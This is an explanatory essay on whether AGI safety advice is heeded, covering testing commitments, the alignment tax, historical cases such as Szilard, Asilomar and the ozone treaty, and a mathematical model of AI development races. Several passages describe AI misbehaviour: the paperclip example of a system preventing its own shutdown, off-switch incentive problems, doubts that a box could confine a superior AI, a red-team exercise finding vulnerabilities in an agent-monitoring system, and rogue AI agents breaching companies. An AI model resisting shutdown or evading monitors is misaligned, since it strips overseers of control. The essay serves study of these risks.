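# Whether AGI safety recommendations are heeded: technical research, outreach and politics

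## What it means for a safety recommendation to be heeded

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ on how capable the system must be. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines it as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the research plan of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sets a higher threshold, requiring a system to perform at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

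Technical AGI safety is research on how to design, train, test and oversee AGI so that it does not cause severe harm. Most of the DeepMind plan deals with two dangers: misuse, where a person sets a capable model to do harm, and misalignment, where the model knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Shah and colleagues propose two defences against misalignment. The developer first trains the model to pursue the intended goals, using other AI systems to help people judge answers they cannot judge alone. In case the training fails, the developer also restricts the finished model's access and monitors it constantly, as a security team would with an employee it does not trust. Researchers began working on such problems long before anyone had built an AGI. Everitt and colleagues defend this early start by comparing it to putting up earthquake-safe buildings in a city where an earthquake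 is unlikely.

AGI safety is a small field. By rough estimates, it had about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, and perhaps 500 more people in AI policy, governance and advocacy. They work at AI companies such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, in universities, and at non-profits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests companies' models.

Most of these people can advise but not decide, and a safety method that works protects nobody if the developer who reaches AGI does not use it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own plan, writing that technical solutions are "only half of the picture" and that governance is "equally if not more important". If one developer trains its model to refuse help with cyberattacks and guards it well against theft, an attacker can still turn to a competitor's less secure model. The safeguard therefore reduces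 the danger only if every frontier developer (every company training models at or near the limit of current capability) adopts something like it, and the plan offers no way to bring that about. The plan also sets aside what it calls structural risks, harms that arise between many people, organisations and AI systems and that no single developer could have prevented, because these often call for new norms or institutions. It also leaves society to decide how much harm counts as severe.

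### Four kinds of recommendation

A recommendation here is advice from safety researchers that a named kind of actor should do or avoid something specific. Recommendations fall into four kinds, which differ mainly in who has to act.

Some safety recommendations concern technical practice, and the developer's own engineers and managers can carry these out alone. The standard example is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause severe harm or could cause it on its own. Shah and colleagues describe a procedure in which the developer works out how an attacker might use a model to do great damage, assembles tasks that require the same skills, and sets in advance the score at which misuse becomes plausible. Only models that score above that threshold need special safeguards, which a separate team then tries to break.

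Other advice concerns how a company organises itself. For example, employees who see a danger should be able to report it without losing their jobs. Executives and boards can arrange this themselves, or a legislature can require it. Connecticut has done so with a narrow law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new American requirements.

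Public rules need legislators and regulators. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that independent experts with access to confidential information verify developers' safety claims, because companies that assess themselves have a poor record in other industries. If a statute required these audits, someone would also have to accredit and oversee the auditors. Of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues define, the upper two are not yet feasible, so nobody could currently comply with a law that required the highest level.

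The remaining kind of recommendation is restraint, and the clearest example is pausing the training of more capable models. A single developer that pauses loses ground to those that continue, so this advice makes most sense when it is addressed to all the leading developers together or to governments able to bind them. In November 2026 California's governor released milder recommendations from experts, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If enacted, they would allow the state to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

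### Five degrees of uptake

To call advice "heeded" without saying how far is to say very little. Five degrees are worth keeping apart:

- Endorsed: the addressee agrees that the advice is right.
- Promised: the addressee publicly undertakes to follow it.
- Required by law: a statute or binding rule obliges the addressee to follow it.
- Carried out: the addressee does it.
- Checked by outsiders: someone independent confirms that it happened, and how well.

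Recommendations do not always pass through these stages in order. Companies take some measures voluntarily, and some laws require measures that nobody has yet taken.

The recommendation that someone other than the developer should test a new model before its release won endorsement easily. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) records that by September 2026 policymakers, industry leaders and advocates were all calling for independent assessment.

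Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that links levels of model capability to required safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes what these frameworks say about external evaluation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". It would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise this loose. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced firmer agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, so every major US developer was now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Participation remained voluntary, and the center had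 no permanent legal standing.

The law only partly covers the recommendation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest, since companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, requires large developers to publish a framework that addresses third-party evaluation, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois requires a similar description and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit of the company's compliance with the statute. But a developer can describe its approach to outside testing without submitting to any. Bills in Congress would have gone further, but Tam notes that none had passed by late November 2026.

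CAISI reported more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the model was capable of. Most third-party testing is shallower than one might expect from that number, though. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators have typically worked through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model and receive its answers. This is a reasonable way to learn whether a model can help design a weapon, but it reveals little about how the company uses the model internally or whether its own monitoring works.

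The last degree is the weakest. Brundage and colleagues observe that when developers do give testers private access, they usually do it under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Government testing has a similar difficulty. An executive order of June 2026 asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before their first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official, the director of the National Security Agency, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The White House settled a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).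 In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Outsiders have looked inside a company a few times. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, in which the evaluator gets roughly the access an employee has. It examined the company's monitoring, not its testing before release, and outsiders have barely begun to check whether the recommendation on testing is followed.

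### The alignment tax

Cost is probably part of the reason companies accepted testing through an interface so much more readily than evaluators inside the building. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts by building the safer system instead of the less safe one. Real cases fall between two extremes described in *alignment tax*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI safety discussion forum LessWrong. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all its usefulness, and the choice is between an unsafe system and none.

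An API test is relatively easy for a developer to accept. The developer opens an account, answers some questions and waits for a report. Embedded evaluators are harder to accept because they may come across trade secrets, may find something embarrassing or legally awkward, and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think careful contracts can contain all three problems. They may be right, but a company has to want the result enough to negotiate the contract.

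The most demanding recommendations can ask a developer to give up what it is trying to build. Everitt and colleagues describe a proposal by the researcher Eric Drexler to keep AI systems specialised, as tools, and to avoid building agents that plan towards long-term goals. They report an objection from Nick Bostrom and the writer Gwern that a more general system is more useful and that competing organisations may be unable to resist building one, rather than that the idea is technically unsound. Companies have since built many agents.

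Both forum entries credit the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways to deal with the tax. One is to persuade developers to accept it or help them coordinate so that they all do, which EA Forum's *alignment tax* groups together. The other is to reduce it by finding less burdensome safety methods. The first is largely outreach, which means informing or persuading AI researchers, companies, officials and the public. The second is technical work, and technical researchers do consider adoption when choosing projects. Shah and colleagues concentrate on measures that fit easily into existing development, partly because time may be short. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests a way of improving a model's behaviour early in training, recommends its method on similar grounds. The developer adds synthetic text to the data it already uses and needs no new algorithm,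 and general capability is only marginally affected. The paper also states that developers are more likely to adopt methods with a low tax, which is a plausible assumption about companies, but its experiments did not measure this.

If the assumption holds, advice that is easy to follow will tend to look influential and demanding advice will tend to look ignored, regardless of merit. How much a developer gives up by following advice also depends on what others do. A month's delay sets a developer back little if its competitors wait too, but possibly a great deal if they don't, which is why researchers have formally modelled the competition between developers.

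### Whether the advice made the difference

A company that does what researchers advised may have had its own reasons, so its behaviour does not prove that the advice had any influence (the attribution problem). Testing for dangerous capabilities also shows the company what its product can do, and a safety policy may reassure customers or make a stricter law less likely.

For example, in May 2026 the largest American developers agreed to outside testing before release, which safety researchers favour. But CAISI justified the agreements by national security and the need to understand international competition in AI, and tied them to the administration's own AI plan. Tom's Hardware adds that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model. The companies may have believed the researchers, wanted good relations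 with Washington, or hoped to avoid being forced to accept testing. Their motives were probably mixed, and the public record doesn't show how much each one mattered.

Timing can also mislead about what prompted a policy. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed its framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. But the June executive order had already told agencies to build a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities, so the breaches may have sped up the work without prompting it.

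Sometimes there is better evidence, such as a document that shows where an idea came from. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, has companies design and disclose their own risk practices while government bodies verify their claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) traces that approach to an earlier advisory document, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, although nobody can say what the legislature would have passed without the report. Commercial explanations also become harder to believe when a developer follows expensive advice that neither law nor customers demanded. Because of the alignment tax, companies are least likely to follow the recommendations that would provide the strongest evidence of influence if they were followed.

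### When the advice is wrong

Safety researchers are sometimes wrong, which makes it harder to say what heeding their advice means. Shah and colleagues warn that early precautions often backfire, and cite the deregulation of American airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. There is little evidence behind advice about systems that do not yet exist, and some of it will prove infeasible or unnecessary. In 2018 Everitt and colleagues admitted that researchers could only guess at the technology and structure of a future AGI. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim survey of the evidence by 75 experts led by Bengio, found that experts disagree about how likely the gravest scenarios are and that every available technical method has limitations.

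A developer or government that ignores a recommendation has failed only if following it was the better course given what people knew at the time. Waiting for proof is not always safe, because a severe enough harm may leave no second chance. Shah and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by calculation before any test. But Shah and colleagues also deliberately postpone addressing some dangers, including superintelligence, because they think safeguards are much easier to design once researchers can see how a capability will arise. A company that rejects advice about superintelligence today may therefore be agreeing with some safety researchers while ignoring others.

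## 1939 to 1987: Scientists' warnings about fission, gene splicing and ozone

Letters, committee papers and interviews show who read old warnings and how they responded, so historians can judge those warnings more confidently than anyone can yet judge the advice AI companies receive. Nuclear fission, gene splicing and the ozone layer often come up in discussions of AGI. In each case a small group of scientists warned about a technology before anyone had observed the harm they feared.

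### Nuclear fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about nuclear explosives since the early 1930s. In January 1939 he learned that scientists had split the uranium nucleus by hitting it with a neutron. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, and someone might build a bomb. Szilard advised physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the question. According to Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists still send papers to journals, to preserve their claims to discoveries, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately.

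Szilard had to persuade only a few people to keep their results secret. Only two groups, one at Columbia University in New York and one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris, were doing the decisive experiment, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office. But physicists who held back results could lose recognition, and Joliot's team feared losing the money it needed to develop nuclear power. Many physicists also thought secrecy was wrong in itself. When Szilard first raised the idea with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later suggested paying young physicists extra if they held back their papers.

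Fermi eventually agreed to go along with the majority. Nearly everyone else Szilard's group approached also promised to cooperate, including leading British physicists, a laboratory in Washington and Niels Bohr, but Joliot refused, and his refusal defeated the plan. He and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group were promoting it. An inaccurate press release had also convinced them that the Americans had already announced the main result. In April 1939 they published their estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

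A second attempt to restrict publication worked, although the US government had declined to impose censorship itself. In June 1940, as German troops overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit asked journal editors to send him papers on fission so that a committee of physicists could review them before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled what American researchers published on fission. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier.

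By then the Columbia physicists were also withholding a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that the project was so far behind for other reasons that this may have made little difference.

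In June 1945, with the bomb nearly ready, James Franck chaired a committee of seven scientists, including Szilard, at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised the US government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. It recommended first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, and then seeking international control of nuclear materials. The scientists addressed the report to the Interim Committee, the group of senior officials under Secretary of War Henry Stimson that handled policy on the bomb.

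Franck and colleagues acknowledged that the government would give up military advantages and perhaps American lives. They thought an arms race would do more harm, and estimated that other nations might catch up with the United States in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), nobody knows whether Stimson ever saw the report, and the Interim Committee had already decided on 1 June to recommend using the bomb without warning. Four other scientists, Compton, Lawrence, Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, told the committee in *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (1945) that scientists were "not unanimous" and that they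 themselves could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. On 21 June the committee sided with them. The government therefore followed the advice of some eminent scientists and ignored others, though it may simply have welcomed support for a decision it had already made.

### Gene splicing

In 1973 biologists learned of a technique that made it far easier to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that an experiment might produce, for example, gut bacteria that cause cancer. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already put one of his experiments on hold after a colleague objected. In July 1974 a committee under Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to defer certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. Baltimore (2022), who helped to organise the appeal, calls it "revolutionary".

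The letter addressed one small research field, and most of its American members depended on a single funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Complying meant delaying some of the most promising experiments in biology, and scientists who waited risked being overtaken by those who did not. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for MIRI, Grace (2015) nevertheless finds that everyone observed the moratorium, including people who disagreed with it.

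The moratorium was also short. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and recommended resuming most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a continued ban on a few. The NIH issued guidelines in 1976 and required the researchers it funded to follow them, and companies followed them voluntarily. Many participants at Asilomar wanted to regulate themselves before Congress did. Grace also describes a law professor's talk, on the last night of the conference, about who would be liable if an experiment hurt someone. The talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day.

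The feared organisms turned out to pose almost no danger, and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules. Scientists still dispute whether the participants should have known the risk was so small. The conference did improve laboratory safety, which had suffered as researchers with no training in handling microbes entered the field. But the biologists' compliance does not show how they would have responded to a danger that persisted. Grace doubts that they would have halted a large part of their research on suspicion alone.

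### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Scientists and environmental groups called for restrictions on CFCs, starting with spray cans. They had to persuade chemical manufacturers, consumer companies and American legislators, and eventually other governments, because CFCs from any country reach the same stratosphere.

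DuPont, the largest producer, warned that restrictions would be ruinously expensive. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) cites the company's estimate that industries directly related to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research. The pledge left DuPont to judge whether the research was credible and the threat significant, much as today's frontier safety frameworks promise outside testing "as appropriate" and let AI companies decide when it is.

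Consumer companies acted first. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans, and others followed. The US government had banned CFC spray cans by October 1978, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*. But in the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent, and political interest faded. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

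In 1985 British scientists announced that a hole was opening in the ozone over Antarctica each spring. The following year DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested, and the company endorsed international limits. DuPont also expected to profit from the limits. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, whose profits had been poor for years, and few competitors could make the substitutes. Buyers would hardly notice the higher price, because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by the end of the century, and later amendments turned the reduction into a phase-out.

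This history does not fit well with what Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* describes as the conventional wisdom, that scientists reach certainty, the public demands action, governments respond and industry then invents substitutes. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s but saw no market for them, and scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole when the politics changed.

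### How experts gain influence

The political scientist Peter Haas used the ozone treaty to develop his theory of how expert advice reaches governments. In *Introduction*, Haas (1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Officials turn to such a network when they are uncertain about a technical subject. If its members take posts in ministries and international bodies, the government can adopt their view of the problem.

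UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Molina, Rowland and other atmospheric scientists, as well as US State Department officials, as members of the network that Haas identified for ozone. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas credits the network's members with a primary role in gathering evidence, passing it to governments and manufacturers, and helping both to write policy. Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on DuPont's commercial interests, the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. The two accounts can be reconciled. DuPont's scientists based their 1986 calculation on models and assumptions similar to those in a World Meteorological Organization report, so outside science had shaped the company's view of the risk. Its prospects in the market for substitutes then made it much easier to act on that view.

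The physicists of 1939 lacked most of what Haas requires. They shared a fear of Hitler, but disagreed about whether a bomb was feasible and whether scientists should ever keep secrets. In 1945 the Franck committee and the scientists advising Stimson agreed on the physics but disagreed about war and diplomacy, on which neither group had special authority. Haas says that international power limits what experts can achieve. Cross (2013) adds in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities* that epistemic communities vary in influence, rather than simply existing or not. Nuclear experts became influential later. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the shared international idea and practice of arms control.

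### When a policy window opens

Haas's theory does not by itself explain why the advice of 1974 led to a treaty in 1987 and not in 1980. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, offered a general account of timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that three things happen largely independently: officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and the political mood shifts. A policy window opens when someone can join a recognised problem to a workable proposal while politicians are willing to act. The window may close soon afterwards, so advocates need to have the proposal ready beforehand.

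A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that moves a known problem up the political agenda, as the AI agents' attacks of 2026 may have done. The ozone hole is a good example. Regulators had proposed wider controls on CFCs in 1980 and chemists had identified candidate substitutes, but neither effort had got far. The image of a hole drew press and public attention that a slow decline in ozone had not. Maxwell and Briscoe call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". The fall of France similarly moved Szilard's secrecy plan up the agenda, after physicists had debated it for more than a year.

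Nobody had fallen ill from gene splicing, so there was no focusing event. The biologists could still act because they needed little from politicians. They could stop their own experiments, and the funder could impose the guidelines without a new law.

### Which conditions mattered

| Warning | Agreement among experts | Evidence of harm | Who had to act | Cost of complying | Military rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
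| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | Low, then higher | Measurements of neutrons, but no bomb | A few laboratories and journals | Credit and possibly funding | Strong |
| Franck Report, 1945 | Divided over policy | Forecasts of an arms race | The US government, then its rivals | Possibly a longer war | Strong |
| Gene splicing, 1974–76 | High, with prominent dissenters | None | One research field and its funder | Delayed experiments | Slight |
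| Ozone, 1974–87 | Rising unevenly | Measured ozone loss from 1985 | A few large producers and many governments | Dearer chemicals, but profits for some producers | Slight |

Evidence seems to have mattered most where compliance was expensive. Biologists accepted a seven-month delay because of a suspected danger. CFC producers had a large business to lose, and DuPont supported limits only after scientists had found the ozone hole and its managers could see a profit in substitutes. The substitutes were expensive, although people sometimes attribute the ozone treaty to cheap ones. They were cheap only relative to the finished product, and a company that expected to sell them had reason to want a ban.

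Military rivalry helped some scientists' recommendations and hurt others. Fear of Germany eventually persuaded American physicists to keep their research secret, because secrecy kept it from the enemy. In 1945 the war with Japan counted against the Franck committee, which was asking its own side to hold back. If AGI followed a similar pattern, governments would be more willing to protect models from foreign theft than to limit what their own companies build.

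### How well the comparison fits AGI

One objection to drawing lessons from these cases is that people remember them because something dramatic happened. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six somewhat similar examples of private actors restraining a technology with little government involvement, two of them Szilard's campaign and Asilomar. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015) counted only two clear cases in which scientists had called for a moratorium on their research until they could meet to discuss it. People have forgotten most warnings that were ignored and proved baseless, and probably many that were followed without fuss. The famous cases are therefore no basis for estimating how often such advice succeeds.

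Comparisons within a single case are somewhat more useful. American physicists rejected secrecy in April 1939 and accepted it in June 1940, and DuPont fought wider controls in 1980 and supported them in 1986. The advice was much the same on both dates in each case, so something else must explain the change. But several conditions changed at once. By the time DuPont switched, the ozone hole had appeared, the company's scientists had revised their forecast, and American regulation looked inevitable.

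Only a small number of companies can train frontier models, which is a helpful similarity between AGI and the older cases. But a CFC was a minor component of a refrigerator, whereas capability is what an AI company sells, so a developer that limits it has no obvious replacement to offer. The nearest equivalent to a profitable substitute would be a safety method that also made models more useful. AI companies also compete far more intensely than the biologists of 1974 did. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that commercial pressure would make a voluntary consensus like Asilomar's harder to reach today.

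AGI safety has no good counterpart to the ozone measurements either. Dangerous-capability evaluations show what a model can do, but they cannot track a gradual approach to losing control of one the way instruments tracked the thinning of the ozone layer. Participants at Asilomar tended to think their own experiments were safe while worrying about other people's, which is a reason not to leave AI developers to assess themselves.

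AI researchers deliberately invoked the precedent when they met at Asilomar in 2017 to agree on principles for their own field. Grace had compared the two fields two years earlier. The greatest difference she found was that the biologists faced experiments that were already scheduled, while people working on AI safety were mostly preparing for dangers at least fifteen years away. That difference has since narrowed. Grace also observed that AI researchers rarely led the effort to reduce AI risk, whereas some of the most eminent molecular biologists of the day signed the 1974 moratorium letter.

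## 2000 to 2022: The first AGI safety proposals and the effort to persuade AI researchers

Most of the first people to warn about AGI did not build AI, so they had to persuade a profession that regarded them as outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Yudkowsky's institute at first intended to build a safe advanced AI itself (Burden 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). It later turned to studying the dangers and took the name MIRI in 2012.

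Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued that a very capable AI could be disastrous without any malice. In Bostrom's best-known example, someone gives a system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system would make more paperclips if it prevented anyone from switching it off and turned the earth into a paperclip factory. More intelligence would help it reach this goal but would give it no reason to choose a better one. The argument was theoretical, since nobody knew how to build such a machine, and even scientists who worried about other technologies were wary of it. Burden quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who placed two prominent writers on runaway machine intelligence "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

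### What the field asked for before 2015

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed the field's existing proposals and sorted them into three groups. Societal proposals call for action by governments, funders or the public. External constraints are restrictions that a developer places on a finished AGI, such as cutting it off from the internet. Internal design means building the AGI to have acceptable goals, or at least to be easy to control.

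Some scholars thought AGI risk was a waste of attention. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the subject an "imprudent pastime" that distracted people from nearer threats. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that ignoring AGI risk makes sense only for someone who is confident that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that early work cannot help, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. They thought nobody could be confident that AGI was remote, because expert predictions of its date varied so widely. They also pointed out that people study asteroid impacts, even though the chance of one threatening civilisation within a century is probably below 0.1 per cent.

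Some of the proposals were far more feasible in 2014 than others. Legislators and diplomats could in principle have regulated research. Richard Posner, an American judge, wanted a federal board to review dangerous scientific projects and forbid those that put human survival at undue risk. The legal scholar Grant Wilson proposed a treaty under which states would regulate or temporarily prohibit a line of research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern".

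Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation but considered it unlikely in the near future, because mainstream academics did not regard AGI as a serious threat. Regulators would also have struggled to distinguish AGI research from ordinary AI research, and a country that held back might only have encouraged its rivals to hurry. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a co-author thought that politicians would not act before an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement as startling as the first Soviet satellite. But after one, they thought, full AGI might arrive before governments could negotiate a treaty.

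Giving up AGI altogether would have required every capable government to agree and to keep agreeing. Sotala and Yampolskiy found no case in which people had permanently abandoned such a general technology, and they did not consider a ban viable. Restricting hardware was more practical. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that faster computing depended on a small number of very expensive chip factories, which nobody could build in secret and governments could easily regulate. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It cited mainly China's military use of the technology, so the controls are weak evidence that officials had listened to AGI safety researchers.

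Proposals for external constraints were clearly addressed to developers, who could put their own systems in a "box" without anyone's permission. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested writing confinement software that was cheap and easy to use, in case a project reached AGI unexpectedly without having invested in security. But they worried that the software would give researchers a false sense of safety, and reported a near-consensus that no box would hold a system far more intelligent than people.

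Sotala and Yampolskiy also doubted that every developer would use constraints, because a restricted AGI is less useful than a free one. Stock-trading programs already made decisions in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one, and the US military planned to move its operators from authorising a robot's attacks to merely supervising them. They expected the owners of an "oracle", an AGI that only answers questions, to face similar pressure to let it act by itself. This is another example of the alignment tax, and it may explain why nobody could be sure that developers would confine an AGI, even though they were able to.

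Technical researchers could start work on the internal design of AGI at once, but they had no AGI to test. One early result concerned an AI with an off switch. If the designers make the AI value being switched off too little, it will resist, and if too much, it will try to provoke people into pressing the switch. An AI that is exactly indifferent to being switched off has a reason to gamble, because it loses nothing by forcing a shutdown whenever the gamble fails. The result identified a real difficulty but did not give developers a solution they could use.

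Several authors recommended funding safety research, which required only one willing donor. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, had proposed an organisation that would fund safety-minded AGI teams as a venture capitalist does, dropping those that made no progress.

For nearly everything else, the field had to persuade AI researchers first. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that laws might not work if developers saw them as annoying hindrances and obeyed only the letter. It might therefore not be enough to convince governments without also convincing the much larger group of people working in AI.

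### A mathematical model of the race

Even developers who accept the warnings may have reason to ignore the advice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams (Armstrong and colleagues call it "enmity"). At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

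Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake only by dropping its safety to just below *s* − *d*. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the losing team. Staying behind is at least as good as overtaking when *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

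The leader therefore chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d* is at least as large as *e*. More safety would tempt its rival to overtake, and less would add risk for no benefit. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum hostility (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 0.7. Halving the hostility to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety to 0.6 and cuts the probability of disaster to 0.4. The trailing team could then win by lowering its safety to 0.3, for an expected value of 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it the same expected value (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so it has no reason to try.

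Both teams in this example know the exact probability of disaster and consider disaster the worst possible outcome, yet when hostility is high, the chance of disaster is still 70 per cent. Helping the teams trust each other would reduce that risk, but telling them that AGI is dangerous would not, because they already know it.

Armstrong and colleagues then average over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A large *μ* means that skill matters a lot and cutting corners gains little. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For *μ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

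| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

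Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that races are safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows no one's capability must weigh a small gain in its chance of winning against a definite increase in danger if it wins. But sharing everyone's capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, full sharing lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent.

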